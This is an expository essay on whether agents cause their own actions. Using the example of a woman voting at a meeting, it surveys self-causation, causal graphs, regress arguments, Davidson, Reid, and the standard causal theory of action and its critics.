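# Can an agent be the cause of its own actions?

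## What the question asks, and the vocabulary of causes

People ordinarily speak of a person as the cause of his or her actions. Philosophers of action, who study how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them, have found it hard to say what this means. Some take it literally and hold that a person is a cause in his or her own right. Others read it as shorthand for causes inside the person, such as desires and intentions. A common worry is that the idea requires something to bring itself about. The question also comes up in formal work, because researchers in several fields now draw causes and effects as diagrams, and anyone who draws a person acting has to decide where in the diagram the person goes.

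Take a small case. Ruth is at a meeting. The chair calls for votes in favour of a motion, and Ruth, who wants it to pass, raises her arm. Someone who asks whether Ruth is the cause of her own action could be asking any of these:

- Does Ruth cause her action? The candidate cause is a person and the candidate effect is her raising her arm.
- Does anything here cause itself? For that, one and the same item would have to be both cause and effect.
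- Does the action start with Ruth? She might be a cause of her arm's going up and still be only a link in a chain that began with a leaflet, or with her upbringing.

These questions can have different answers. A domino in the middle of a row causes its neighbour to fall, but nothing starts with that domino, and it does not cause itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes philosophers called volitionists, who trace action to acts of will that nothing causes. If they are right, Ruth's vote starts with her even though neither she nor anything else caused the act of will behind it. The same entry reports wide agreement that agents initiate their actions, but no agreement about what initiating consists in. In this report, "origination" means that an action starts with the agent and does not merely pass through him or her.

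### Events, things, actions and results

An event is something that happens. The philosopher David Lewis's examples in *Causal Explanation* include flashes, battles, strolls, falls and kisses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes several theories of what events are. Jaegwon Kim holds that an event consists of a property, an object that has it and a time, such as rising, Ruth's arm and noon. A coarser view is that an event is a region of space and time, so everything that happens in one region is one event. Donald Davidson's example of a metal ball that spins on a hotplate while it heats up is a problem for the coarser view, since the heating warms the surrounding air and the spinning apparently does not. The dispute matters here because a claim that an event causes itself depends on when two descriptions refer to the same event.

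Ruth exists before and after the vote, and she remains the same person as she changes. Philosophers call a persisting thing like her a substance, as opposed to an event, which happens at a particular time. Chairs and acids are substances too.

Ruth's action is raising her arm, and its result is her arm's rising. "Result" is used here in the technical sense von Wright (1963) gives it in the chapter *Act and Ability* of *Norm and Action*, where the result of an act is the change that must come about for the act to count as done. Someone has opened a window only if the window ends up open, at least briefly. Anything that follows from the result by causal necessity, such as a drop in the room's temperature, is a consequence. An act is therefore tied logically to its result but causally to its consequences. If the teller is looking away when Ruth's arm goes up, the count does not change, but she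 has still raised her arm. Von Wright adds that the distinction is relative to the act under discussion. The drop in temperature is a consequence of opening the window but the result of cooling the room, which is also an act.

The result can occur without the action. If a neighbour grabs Ruth's wrist and pulls it up, her arm rises, but she has not raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* has a subtler example, in which a woman uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. Although both arms are hers, only the right arm's movement is an action. The left arm's movement is an effect of that action, much as a bulb lighting up is an effect of someone turning on the light.

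Most philosophers of action say that actions are events, but von Wright denied this, as do Alvarez and Hyman (1998) in *Agents and their Actions*. Alvarez and Hyman take an action to be an agent's causing of an event, and that event is the action's result. They depart from the tradition partly because treating the action as another event that the agent causes threatens to start a regress.

The debate involves two kinds of causation. In the first, event causation, one event or state brings about another, as when the contraction of Ruth's muscles makes her arm rise. Someone who thinks all causation is event causation can still say "Ruth caused her arm to rise", but will treat that as shorthand for a longer sentence about events or states involving Ruth.

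In agent causation, a persisting thing such as a person causes an event, and this can't be restated as one event causing another. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, illustrates the difference with a line from Aristotle in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. The staff's motion causes the stone's motion, which is event causation, and Chisholm traces similar causes back through the hand and muscles to the brain. But he holds that the man, rather than another event, causes some event in this chain, presumably one in the brain.

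### Why nothing causes itself in the strict sense

Strict self-causation would mean that a single thing or event is a cause of itself. The usual argument against it starts from the idea that causes are difference-makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds this idea in Hume, who wrote of cause and effect in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Ruth's intention passes this test as a cause of her arm's rising if her arm would have stayed down without it.

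Now put the rising in both places. If the arm's rising had not occurred, the arm's rising would not have occurred. That is true, but it is just as true of every sneeze and every eclipse, and it would be true whatever had produced them. If passing the test were enough, every event would be a cause of itself and saying so would give no information about any of them. Lewis accordingly built a restriction into his definition. For two events c and e that actually occur:

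e causally depends on c if and only if c and e are distinct and, had c not occurred, e would not have occurred.

"Distinct" is stronger than "not identical" because it also requires that neither event be part of the other or imply the other. Nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", so writing the name depends on writing the two letters in the sense of Hume's phrase. But writing the letters is part of writing the name, so it isn't a cause of it.

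If a cause must be distinct from its effect, then nothing can cause itself, because nothing is distinct from itself. The requirement of distinctness does not follow from difference-making, the idea that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. By that test alone, everything would count as a cause of itself, and the word "cause" would no longer distinguish causes from anything else. This is the case for requiring distinctness, and *Causation and Distinct Events*, a chapter in *Time and Cause*, reports that virtually everyone who works on causation accepts the requirement. The same reasoning applies to persons. Ruth would never have existed if she had never existed, but that is no reason to think she brought herself into being.

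Lewis leaves one gap, which he describes in his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). He requires the events to be distinct at each step of dependence, but he also counts a chain of such steps as causation. In a time-travel story, an event c might depend on a distinct event d that depends in turn on c, which would make c a cause of itself by way of d. So the argument rules out direct self-causation but not self-causation through a loop, though an ordinary vote involves no such loop.

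Cases that only seem to be self-causation are far more common. Lewis describes a public address system turned up until it howls from feedback. Each part of the howl after the first is caused by an earlier part, so cause and effect are always distinct, even though the howl seems to keep itself going. Lewis allows that the howling causes itself "piecemeal", in a derivative sense.

Lewis applies the same idea to raising an arm. Suppose the raising is a long event that begins in the brain, runs down the nerves, contracts the muscles and ends with the arm going up (the rising). An early part of the raising causes the rising, and Lewis thinks that is enough for us to say that the raising causes the rising, even though the rising is part of it. Anyone who accepts this can say that Ruth's action made her arm go up without saying that anything made itself happen.

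People who say that agents cause their actions are seldom talking about strict self-causation. In Chisholm's account, the cause is a person and the effect is a brain event. He concludes that each of us, in acting, is "a prime mover unmoved", by which he means that nothing causes us to cause the events we cause, not that we create or move ourselves. O'Connor (1995), in *Agent Causation*, prefers "not wholly moved movers", which avoids suggesting that nothing acts on us at all.

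Philosophers who explain action by event causation treat desires and intentions as causes and bodily movements as their effects, and these are also distinct. For Alvarez and Hyman, the agent is the cause and the action's result is the effect. Cause and effect remain distinct even when the verb is reflexive. When Ruth washes herself, she is both the one who acts and the one acted upon, but what she causes is her becoming clean, which is distinct from Ruth herself.

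### The vote as a causal graph

A causal graph gives a more exact way of writing down what depends on what. Its nodes are variables, each of which can take different values, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Three variables will do for Ruth:

- D is 1 if she wants the motion to pass, and 0 if not.
- I is 1 if she intends to raise her arm, and 0 if not.
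- A is 1 if her arm rises, and 0 if it stays down.

The graph is D → I → A. "Directly" here means only that no other variable in the model comes between the cause and its effect. If the modeller adds a variable M for the contraction of Ruth's muscles, I → M → A may replace the arrow from I to A, even though nothing about Ruth has changed.

The arrows show which variables matter to which, but not how. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and some random noise:

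- D = N₁
- I = D × N₂
- A = I × N₃

The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are each 0 or 1 and stand for everything the modeller has left out. N₂ is 0 if Ruth is daydreaming when the chair calls the vote, and N₃ is 0 if she has a cramp. If the noise terms are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 respectively, the chance that her arm goes up is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.53.

D is exogenous, which means that it has no cause inside the model. Ruth's wanting the motion to pass may still have a cause outside it, such as a leaflet that persuaded her and that the modeller left out. The fact that D is exogenous therefore does not show that the action starts with Ruth.

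Such a model is causal because of how it treats interventions. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, overriding that variable's usual equation and leaving all the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The flame ordinarily depends on the gas level and the igniter, but someone could intervene by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, while the gas knob stays where it was. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into the variable and keeps every arrow out of it. An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x).

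Suppose a hypnotist performs do(I = 1) by planting in Ruth the intention to raise her arm. The equation for I becomes I = 1, the arrow from D disappears, and the chance that her arm rises goes up to 0.99. The chance that she wants the motion to pass stays at 0.6, because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. By contrast, an onlooker who learns that Ruth, left to herself, intends to raise her arm can conclude that she wants the motion to pass, since the equation would otherwise have made I equal to 0. The neighbour who hauls her wrist upward performs do(A = 1), which changes neither her desire nor her intention. People carry out the interventions in these examples, but the definition does not require this. An intervention has "no essential connection with human action", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

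Interventions also give the arrows their meaning. There is an arrow from I to A because changing I by intervention changes A when the other variables are held at some suitable setting. This is again causation as difference-making, here between variables rather than single events. To establish that Ruth's intention caused her arm to rise at noon, we need the variables' actual values as well as the general claim that whether she intends to raise her arm affects whether it rises. No path in the graph leads from a variable back to itself. Models that allow a self-loop, an arrow from a variable to itself, raise difficulties of their own.

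No node in the graph is labelled "Ruth" or "the agent". D and I are states of hers and A is something that happens to her arm, but Ruth is a persisting thing, not a variable with values. Adding a variable for whether she exists would not pick out what she does, because it would affect A in the same way it would affect whether she sneezes, and it would equal 1 even when the neighbour lifts her arm. A philosopher who explains action by event causation will say that nothing is missing, because Ruth's part in the vote is simply the part that her desire and intention play. A defender of agent causation will say that the graph leaves out the one cause that makes the vote hers.

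## Why agents may cause the results of their actions but not the actions

Defenders of agent causation, who count Ruth herself among the causes of what happened at the meeting, disagree about what she causes. Alvarez and Hyman believe she causes her arm's rising, which is the result of her action, but not her action of raising it. Others have said that agents cause their actions. Richard Taylor, for instance, wrote in 1966 that nothing counts as an act without "an essential reference to an agent as the cause of that act". Alvarez and Hyman quote this remark and believe that the view it expresses has helped to make the whole idea of agent causation look unsound.

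The two claims differ by little more than "raising" and "rising", but only the claim about raising leads to a regress.

### The regress of causings

Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

1. An action is an event that its agent causes.
2. Ruth's raising her arm is an action, so Ruth causes it.
3. Her causing it either is an action or is not.
4. If it is, then by step 1 it is another event that she causes, and the same question comes up about her causing of that. If the answer is yes every time, she causes her action, causes the causing of her action, causes the causing of the causing of her action, and so on without end.
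5. If it is not, then some causings of events by agents are actions and others are not, and anyone who accepts step 1 owes a principle that separates them.

Alvarez and Hyman call the endless series absurd, but that leaves open what principle would stop it. A natural proposal is that a causing counts as an action only if it is intentional. People intend to vote, but hardly anyone intends to cause the causing of their own vote, so the series should stop after a step or two.

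Suppose Ruth raised her arm intentionally. If actions are events that agents cause, then an intentional action is surely one that the agent caused intentionally. So Ruth's causing of her action was intentional and, by the proposed principle, was itself an action. Since it was an intentional action, she must have caused it intentionally too, and so on without end. The same regress arises for free or voluntary actions.

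This reply assumes that if she did it intentionally, she intentionally caused her doing it. Someone could reject that inference, since an action may be intentional because of the agent's reasons for doing it, however she causes it. That position is coherent, but it needs to explain how Ruth can raise her arm on purpose while causing the raising only incidentally. Alvarez and Hyman do not claim to have excluded every possible principle. They say that nobody has recommended another one, and they reject step 1 "pro tem". Their argument therefore puts the burden of proof on people who say that agents cause their actions, but it does not prove them wrong.

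### Davidson's dilemma about primitive actions

In "Agency" (1971, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson attacks the same claim in a different way. He asks what relation between a person and an event makes the event that person's action. Ordinary event causation gives part of the answer. If a queen moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear, the killing is hers because her hand's movement causes his death. But this only extends her agency from something she did to its effects. Some action must be one that she does not perform by performing another, and Davidson calls such actions primitive. Event causation between her actions and their effects cannot explain why a primitive action is hers, because no earlier action of hers causes it.

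Perhaps, then, the queen herself causes her primitive action of moving her hand. Davidson asks whether her causing it is a separate event from the action.

- Suppose it is separate. If the causing is an action, then she moved her hand by doing something else, and moving her hand was not primitive after all. If the causing is not an action, then the explanation of agency appeals to a causing that is not a doing, which is more obscure than agency was.
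- Suppose it is not separate. Then to say that she caused her moving of her hand is to say no more than that she moved it.

Alvarez and Hyman's regress argument depends on an endless series of causings being absurd. Davidson's argument needs only one extra action, because that already contradicts the assumption that the agent's moving her hand was a primitive action. Showing that an endless series of causings is harmless would therefore answer Alvarez and Hyman but not Davidson. Davidson also considers a possibility that the regress argument does not address, that the causing and the action are the same event. He objects that the word "cause" then adds nothing.

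When a brick breaks a window, we can expand the explanation to include the brick's motion and then look for a law that connects such motions with breakages. Davidson finds nothing like this in agent causation, where "no law lurks", and infers that calling agents causes does not help us understand action.

That inference goes further than the dilemma, which is only about an agent causing her action. Saying that the queen caused her hand to move adds something to saying that her hand moved, because it rules out a courtier having jogged her elbow. It adds nothing to saying that she moved her hand, but on Alvarez and Hyman's view it isn't meant to, because it spells out what that statement implies.

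The complaint about explanation remains. Chisholm had considered a version of it some years earlier, when he asked how an agent's causing an event differs from the event's just happening. He answers only that in the first case the agent caused it. But he points out that event causation faces the same question, since the only way to say how "B caused A" differs from "B happened and then A happened" is that in the first case B was the cause. This is a fair answer to anyone who finds agent causation uniquely unintelligible, but a poor one to Davidson, whose point is that an event cause leads to a law and an agent cause does not. Philosophers also dispute whether a persisting thing is the right sort of thing to be a cause at all.

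### Two senses of "movement"

The claim that agents cause their actions seems obvious despite its problems, and Alvarez and Hyman trace part of its appeal to the grammar of the verb "move". The verb can be transitive, as in "the curate moved the lectern", or intransitive, as in "the lectern moved". English has separate transitive and intransitive verbs in "raise" and "rise", but it uses "move" both ways. As a result, "a movement of Ruth's arm" can refer either to her moving it, which is an action, or to its moving, which is an event that could also have happened because a neighbour pulled on her wrist.

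It is then easy to argue like this:

- Ruth causes a movement of her arm.
- Her action is a movement of her arm.
- Therefore Ruth causes her action.

The first premise, that the agent causes the movement, is plainly true if "movement" means the arm's moving. But the second, that the movement is her action, is true only if "movement" means her moving the arm. If the word has this meaning in the first premise too, the premise merely asserts the conclusion that she causes her action.

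Alvarez and Hyman say that Taylor commits this fallacy and that Chisholm appears to commit a similar one. Chisholm uses the medieval terms "transeunt" for event causation and "immanent" for agent causation. In his view, whenever a man does something A, he makes a brain event happen by immanent causation, and the brain event makes A happen by transeunt causation.

In Ruth's case, the letter A in that sentence has to stand for two different things. One is her action, raising her arm. The other is her arm's rising, which the brain event brings about.

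The charge is right about the sentence, but it weakens the theory behind it only slightly. If we replace the second "A" with "the result of A", the theory becomes that Ruth causes a brain event, which causes her arm to rise. This version doesn't require her to cause her action. It also doesn't start a regress at the brain, because Chisholm says of the agent and the brain event that "there was nothing that he did to cause it".

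This is very close to what Davidson found obscure, a causing that is not a doing. Chisholm tries to make it less strange with A. I. Melden's distinction between doing something and making something happen. A man who picks up a staff also makes air particles move, relieves some blades of grass of pressure and perhaps shifts a shadow, and he may not know that he is making these things happen. The brain event is similar, except that it causes the staff's motion, whereas these other events are effects of that motion. Davidson rejects the distinction and counts all of these as things the man does. Someone who is writing may be intentionally making ten carbon copies without knowing whether all ten are coming out. So a man's ignorance of his brain is no reason to deny that he does something to it. He does know the brain event under one description, as whatever has to happen in his body for his arm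 to go up.

### Actions as causings of results

Alvarez and Hyman argue that to act is to exercise a power to cause events. On their view, killing is causing a death, and raising an arm is causing the arm to rise. Inanimate things can also be agents. When the sun melts a bar of chocolate, the sun is the agent and the chocolate's melting is the result. Unlike the sun, people can choose whether to use their powers, and can choose for reasons.

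Results also determine how many actions an agent has performed. Two descriptions refer to the same action if and only if the result is the same event. If Fred is the Secretary of State, then Mary's making Fred blush and her making the Secretary of State blush are one action, because there was only one blush. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, she performs two actions, because the lever's motion caused the trap's opening and these are different events.

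Alvarez and Hyman sensibly say that agents do not "normally" cause their actions, since there can be exceptions. Ruth might get herself to vote by promising a friend beforehand that she would. One of her actions would then lead to another, but this does not show that agents cause all their actions.

Alvarez and Hyman give a separate argument that actions are not events. If Ruth's raising her arm were an event, they argue, it would be either the arm's rising or the cause of it. It cannot be the arm's rising, because causing something is different from the thing caused, just as making a pot is different from the pot. If it were the cause, it would presumably be an event in her nervous system, which nobody could see without special apparatus, yet everyone at the meeting saw her raise her arm. The argument omits a third possibility, that the raising is a longer event whose last part is the arm's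 rising. Alvarez and Hyman mention such views in a footnote, objecting only that they make actions partly invisible. This objection is weak, because people can see an action by seeing part of it, as they see a house when they see only its front.

The regress arises only if actions are events and agents cause them. Denying that agents cause their actions therefore avoids it, whether or not actions are events.

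#### Raising an arm

Arms suit the view well. An arm can rise without anyone's raising it, so there is a clear event for the agent to cause. The difficulty is that other events come first, in the brain and nerves. If Ruth causes those, then she raises her arm by doing something else, and raising it is not a basic action. (Alvarez and Hyman call an action basic if its result is not an effect of the result of another action by the same agent.)

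Alvarez and Hyman test this with the case of a man who raises his arm because he wants certain events to occur in his brain, namely the ones that make arms go up. The events do occur, but Alvarez and Hyman attribute them to parts of the man's body and not to the man. They say he only made sure that the events *had* occurred, by doing something whose result such events always cause. If he had caused them, then presumably everyone who raises an arm would cause such events too. Alvarez and Hyman are unsure whether he caused his muscles to contract, and suspect that the boundary between what he causes and what parts of his body cause is vague.

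So they place the agent's first effect in the arm, or perhaps the muscles, whereas Chisholm places it in the brain. This is a real disagreement about where a person's agency starts. But an event in the arm, the muscles or the brain is a result, and none of these views implies that Ruth causes the action itself.

#### Killing by poison

Davidson thinks that the queen's moving her hand and her killing the king are one action under two descriptions. Once she has moved her hand in that way, she has nothing more to do, and the poison only has to take effect. As he puts it, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Alvarez and Hyman count two actions, because the hand's moving and the king's death are two events. The fact that the queen needed to do nothing more does not show that there was only one action. If a white billiard ball strikes a red one hard enough, nothing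 else has to happen for the red ball to start moving, yet the strike and the start of the red ball's movement are different events.

Both views have an awkward consequence about time. Suppose a woman poisons a king on Tuesday in Elsinore and he dies on Thursday in Horsholm. If the killing is the same event as the movement of her hand, it was over on Tuesday, while the king was still alive. Alvarez and Hyman would say that she killed him last week in Denmark, and that the case allows no more precise direct answer to when and where she killed him.

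Whether agents cause their actions does not depend on who is right about this. According to Davidson, if the queen's moving her hand had caused her killing of the king, she would have caused herself to kill him. She did not cause herself to kill him, though she did cause his death.

#### Deciding and keeping still

Now suppose that Ruth made up her mind ten minutes before the vote, while sitting motionless. She did something, but its result is not obvious. Davidson counts deciding and computing as bodily movements only by using "movement" in a sense he admits is generous, and he then sets them aside as troublesome.

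To extend the results view to this case, we need an event that is related to Ruth's deciding as her arm's rising is to her raising it. The best candidate is the start of her intention to vote for the motion. Alvarez and Hyman allow the result of an action to be the start of a state. Someone who parks a car brings about the state of the car's being parked, and the event the driver causes is the beginning of that state. Alvarez (2010), in *Thomas Reid*, also counts mental changes among the things agents bring about at will. An intention can apparently start without a decision, as it would if a hypnotist planted it in Ruth, just as an arm can rise without anyone's raising it.

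The evidence is weaker for decisions. We can see an arm go up when its owner hasn't raised it, but the distinction between deciding and coming to intend rests on an argument about an imaginary hypnotist. A philosopher might reply that a decision is just the event of coming to intend in the ordinary way, and that Ruth causes that event. Her decision would then be an action that she causes, and the regress would start again. So if agents ever cause their actions, decisions are the most likely case.

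Keeping still raises a different problem, because it need not involve causing any event. For example, members opposed to a motion might vote against it by leaving their arms down. Alvarez and Hyman accept that refraining is therefore not an action, though it can be intentional and people can deserve credit or blame for it. Some readers will take this as a reason to define action more broadly, but a definition that included refraining would not show that people cause their refrainings.

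### Reid on willing and exertion

Many agent-causal theories descend from that of the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, whose account centres on decisions. In his *Essays on the Active Powers* (1788), he says that a free agent has power over the determinations of his own will, that is, over what he decides to do. He attributes the standard objection to Hobbes. The objection is that if having power over the will means that we may will something if we will to, then each act of will needs an earlier one, in "an infinite series of wills".

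Reid, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, replies that the determination of the will is an effect and must have a cause, but that the cause is a person. If it is the person whose will it is, he acts freely. No earlier act of will comes into it, so the series never begins. (Galen Strawson's regress, in which an agent would have to choose the character behind each choice, is a separate argument about where actions originate.)

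Reid also says, however, that a power produces nothing unless the agent exerts it. This invites the regress of causings in a new form:

- An exertion of power is an event.
- Every event has a cause that produces it by exerting power.
- When an agent acts freely, the cause of the exertion is the agent.

It follows that Ruth must exert her power in order to exert her power, and so on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid did not explicitly address this problem. He did deny that an act of will needs a prior act of will. It is natural to add that an exertion needs no prior exertion, and Reid's defenders have done so by rejecting different parts of the argument.

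William Rowe accepts that exertions are events but holds that it is logically impossible for an agent to cause one. His view requires an exception to Reid's principle that every event has a cause. Paul Hoffman, in *Thomas Reid's notion of exertion* (2006), points out that Reid uses "exertion" sometimes for exercising a power, sometimes for activating it and sometimes for trying to activate it. Hoffman avoids the regress by holding that some events need no earlier activation of a power. Timothy O'Connor denies that an exertion is an event. He takes it to be the relation between the agent and what the agent brings about, and holds that we need not find a cause for a relation of that kind. Yeomans (2006), in *Thomas Reid and Some Regress Arguments*, prefers a similar answer, that an exertion is not an event in the sense of a change that a thing undergoes, but notes that Rowe found this implausible.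 There is no consensus. *Reid's Regress* (Terence Cuneo and Randall Harp, 2019) rejects several of the existing solutions, including Rowe's, but concludes that Reid's theory, properly understood, generates no regress.

Alvarez is less forgiving of Reid, who believed both that agents cause their volitions by exerting power and that every exertion of power requires an act of will. The second belief was his main reason for restricting active power to creatures with wills. Together, the two beliefs make every volition depend on an earlier one, despite what he said to Hobbes. If Ruth can cause a volition without a prior one, it is hard to see why she could not cause her arm to rise without one too. Either every exertion needs a volition or none does. Alvarez concludes that volitions, understood as events that agents cause in order to cause other events, serve no useful purpose. She attributes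 their place in Reid's theory to his belief that matter is inert and has to be moved by mind. Without them, Ruth causes her arm to rise directly, at will.

This argument shows that an agent-causal theory gains nothing by requiring a volition before every movement, but it leaves open whether people sometimes form volitions.

### Keeping agent causation without the claim

O'Connor's treatment of exertion carries over to action in general. Some agent-causal theories say that the basic action is the first event in a chain, perhaps an event in the brain, and that the agent causes it. According to *O’Connor’s argument for indeterminism*, O'Connor thinks that if S is the agent and e the first event, the basic action is not e but the whole complex, S's-causing-of-e. In his words, "the relational complex" constitutes the action, and no causal relation holds between the agent and the action. Alvarez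 and Hyman list both O'Connor and John Bishop as denying that agents cause their actions while still holding that actions are events. *A Defence of Agent-Causal Libertarianism* (Tomic 2020) also says that agents cause events by acting and do not cause their actions, but it presents O'Connor as an opponent on this point, which is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's own words.

If Ruth's causing of an event is itself an event, we can ask what causes it. O'Connor and Bishop therefore have to answer this question, while Alvarez and Hyman do not, because they deny that causings are events. But the regress returns only if the answer has to be "Ruth". Someone could say that nothing causes it, or that other events do, and neither answer implies that Ruth has performed another action.

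### Whether the series would be vicious

An infinite number of causings is not in itself a problem, though the argument so far has assumed that an endless series of them would be. When Ruth's arm goes up, it displaces an enormous number of air molecules. Each displacement is a different event, so by Alvarez and Hyman's way of counting, each is the result of a different action of hers. If motion can be divided without limit, there may be infinitely many such results, which would be odd but would not prevent her from voting.

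If Ruth had to complete each causing in the series before she could perform the next, she could never raise her arm, because there would be no first causing to start from. But the claim that agents cause their actions doesn't imply that the causings happen one after another, or that each is a means to the next. Similarly, if it is true that Ruth voted, then it is true that it is true that she voted, and so on forever, but nobody has to establish the later truths before the earlier ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm, in work from 1979, accepted the series and defended its coherence, and that James Van Cleve argued in 2015 that it is harmless. Van Cleve says that an agent who causes an action thereby causes the causing of it, and that the growing complexity of the description "is matched by no corresponding complexity in the fact described".

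This weakens the charge of absurdity. If Van Cleve is right, Ruth performed one action, not infinitely many, and we can describe it at any length we like. But Davidson's other complaint still applies, because if her causing of her action is nothing over and above her action, then saying that she caused it tells us nothing more than that she did it.

The series is a more serious problem if the claim is meant to explain what makes an event an action, which is how Taylor's remark reads. Suppose Ruth's raising her arm is an action only because her causing it is an action, and that her causing it is an action only because her causing of that causing is one. Then each answer raises the same question about the next causing, and we never learn what distinguishes a vote from a twitch. We could avoid this by saying that her causing makes the raising an action whether or not the causing is itself an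 action. But then some causings by agents are not actions, and we again need the principle that Alvarez and Hyman could not find. The results view needs no such principle. Ruth's vote is an action because she caused her arm to rise, and her arm's rising does not have to be an action for her to have caused it.

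## Whether the agent itself or its mental states do the causing

Most philosophers of action would agree that Ruth causes her arm to rise, but many would add that her causing it consists in something more basic. On their view, her desire for the motion to pass and her belief that raising her arm would help caused her arm to go up. Defenders of agent causation reply that this account leaves out Ruth herself.

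### The standard causal theory

In its simplest form, as in *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009), the theory is that an action is a bodily movement caused jointly by a desire that things be a certain way and a belief that some movement the agent can make directly has a suitable chance of making them that way. A movement that comes about in any other way merely happens to her. In many later versions, an intention comes between this pair of mental states and the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, most philosophers of action now doubt that intentions are just combinations of desires and beliefs, because intentions have roles of their own in long-term planning and in guiding an action.

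People who accept this theory can still say "Ruth did it". Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, sets out the translation as a schema:

A substance caused an event if and only if another event involving that substance caused it.

Here s is Ruth, e₂ is her arm's rising, and e₁ might be her coming to intend to raise it. The same schema covers a wrecking ball that knocks down a wall, but it is too broad to be an account of acting. If someone shoves Ruth into a table and a glass falls off, an event involving Ruth caused the fall, but she did not act. Requiring e₁ to be a desire or an intention helps, but a desire can cause Ruth's body to move in a freakish way without her acting, and philosophers dispute whether any definition can exclude all such cases.

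Clarke points out that the theory does not need a definition. It is enough if each case of a person's causing something consists in some process of events causing events, even if no formula picks out the right processes in general. Philosophers then say that the events "realise" the agent's causing. Similarly, every payment consists in some physical process, such as coins changing hands or a signal passing between banks, but nobody could list in physical terms everything that would count as a payment. A defender of agent causation therefore has to show that a person's causing something does not consist in events causing events at all, not just that "she did it" cannot be translated into statements about events.

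### Velleman's search for the agent

Clarke quotes David Velleman's 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, which objects that in the standard story of action "nobody—that is, no person—does anything". In that story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is only the place where these events happen.

Velleman conceded that the standard theory gives sufficient conditions for action, but he thought it missed "human action par excellence". An addict may inject heroin while knowing that it would be better to resist. Someone who has snapped at a friend may say afterwards that it was her resentment speaking. In both cases a desire and a belief cause what the person does, so the theory counts it as her action, yet she disowns the desire. Velleman concluded that the theory does not capture what it is for an agent to take part in what she does.

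Adding a further attitude may not help. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people identify with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them, but someone could disown this further desire too. Velleman looks for an attitude that the agent cannot disown and that plays the causal role we attribute to her, because he also wants to avoid appealing to irreducible agent causation.

Velleman gives the agent's role to the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose Ruth wants the motion to pass but also wants to stay on good terms with a neighbour who opposes it. We would ordinarily say that she weighs the two considerations and decides between them. On Velleman's view, her decision consists in the desire to act in accordance with reasons adding its force to the motive with the better reasons behind it.

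This desire might fail to be Ruth's own, even if she can't argue herself out of it. Suppose she is tired of being sensible and wishes she could sometimes act for no reason at all. If she decides that there are good reasons to care less about reasons, the desire she wants to be rid of is what moved her to that conclusion. She can't reject it by thinking critically about it, because it drives the thinking, as the addict's desire for heroin does not. But someone who can't order lunch without listing pros and cons might well regard her need for reasons as an affliction, just as the addict regards the craving.

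Velleman's proposal is also ambiguous between two desires. One is the desire to act for some reason or other, which perhaps nobody could lose and still be an agent. But that desire doesn't favour either side, since Ruth has some reason to vote each way. The other is the desire to act for the *best* reasons. It would favour one side, but people can lack it and still act, as when they take a third drink knowing they shouldn't. Velleman needs a single desire that no agent can lose and that also tips the balance.

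The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on agency gives a blunter objection from Alfred Mele. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these, so no desire can be the agent. Velleman could answer that the desire only plays the agent's role, but Mele thinks this is at best a metaphor. He also has a simpler diagnosis of the addict, which is that she does take part in what she does, but in a defective way. If Mele is right, the standard theory does not leave out the agent, and what it takes to act with self-control is a separate question.

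Michael Bratman agrees with Velleman that self-government needs something extra. For Bratman, this is a person's long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons, because these policies help unify her as an agent over time. He allows that she may be able to disown them.

### Hornsby's reply

In *Agency and Alienation* (Hornsby 2004), Jennifer Hornsby argues that nobody should look for the agent among an action's causes, because an action just is someone's doing something. On her view, anyone who has picked out the event of Ruth's raising her arm has already picked out Ruth.

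Hornsby traces the search for a relation between agents and their actions to Thomas Nagel's picture, in which everything people do belongs to a larger course of events that nobody "does" and that simply happens. She denies that Ruth either does or causes her action, though we are tempted to say so once we accept the picture. When Ruth raises her arm, her raising it is the action, and she does not stand in some further relation of doing to that event. Agents cause what follows from their actions, not the actions themselves. When a driver slams on the brakes, both she and her slamming on the brakes make the car stop. Alvarez and Hyman also deny that agents cause their actions, but unlike Hornsby here, they deny that actions are events.

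To show what is wrong with Nagel's picture, Hornsby imagines a woman, Jane, who hears a full account of the nerve signals and chemistry behind an arm movement, with no mention of the organism they occur in. Jane learns how the arm comes to move, but the account doesn't include anyone moving it. Hornsby thinks Jane would be right to be puzzled if told that she now knew everything that happens when a person moves an arm at will.

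We all accept that Ruth raised her arm because she wanted the motion to pass. Hornsby sees three steps from this harmless remark to the standard theory:

1. Ruth's wanting something becomes an item inside her with causal powers.
2. The fact that her wanting explains what she did becomes the claim that this item caused her action.
3. Her action becomes a movement of her body.

Anyone who distinguishes Ruth's raising her arm from the arm's rising will be suspicious of the third step. The second step is doubtful too, since we can explain why a window broke by citing its fragility without supposing that the fragility broke it.

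In place of the standard theory, Hornsby says that Ruth raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it rises because she tries. Hornsby admits that this is circular, because it relies on the capacity to raise an arm to say what raising one is. The account is still causal. Hornsby says Velleman's extra desire "brings too little too late", too little because whole human beings act, rather than things in their minds, and too late because people are already involved in the causes of what they do, as Ruth was when she sat through the debate and came to want the motion to pass.

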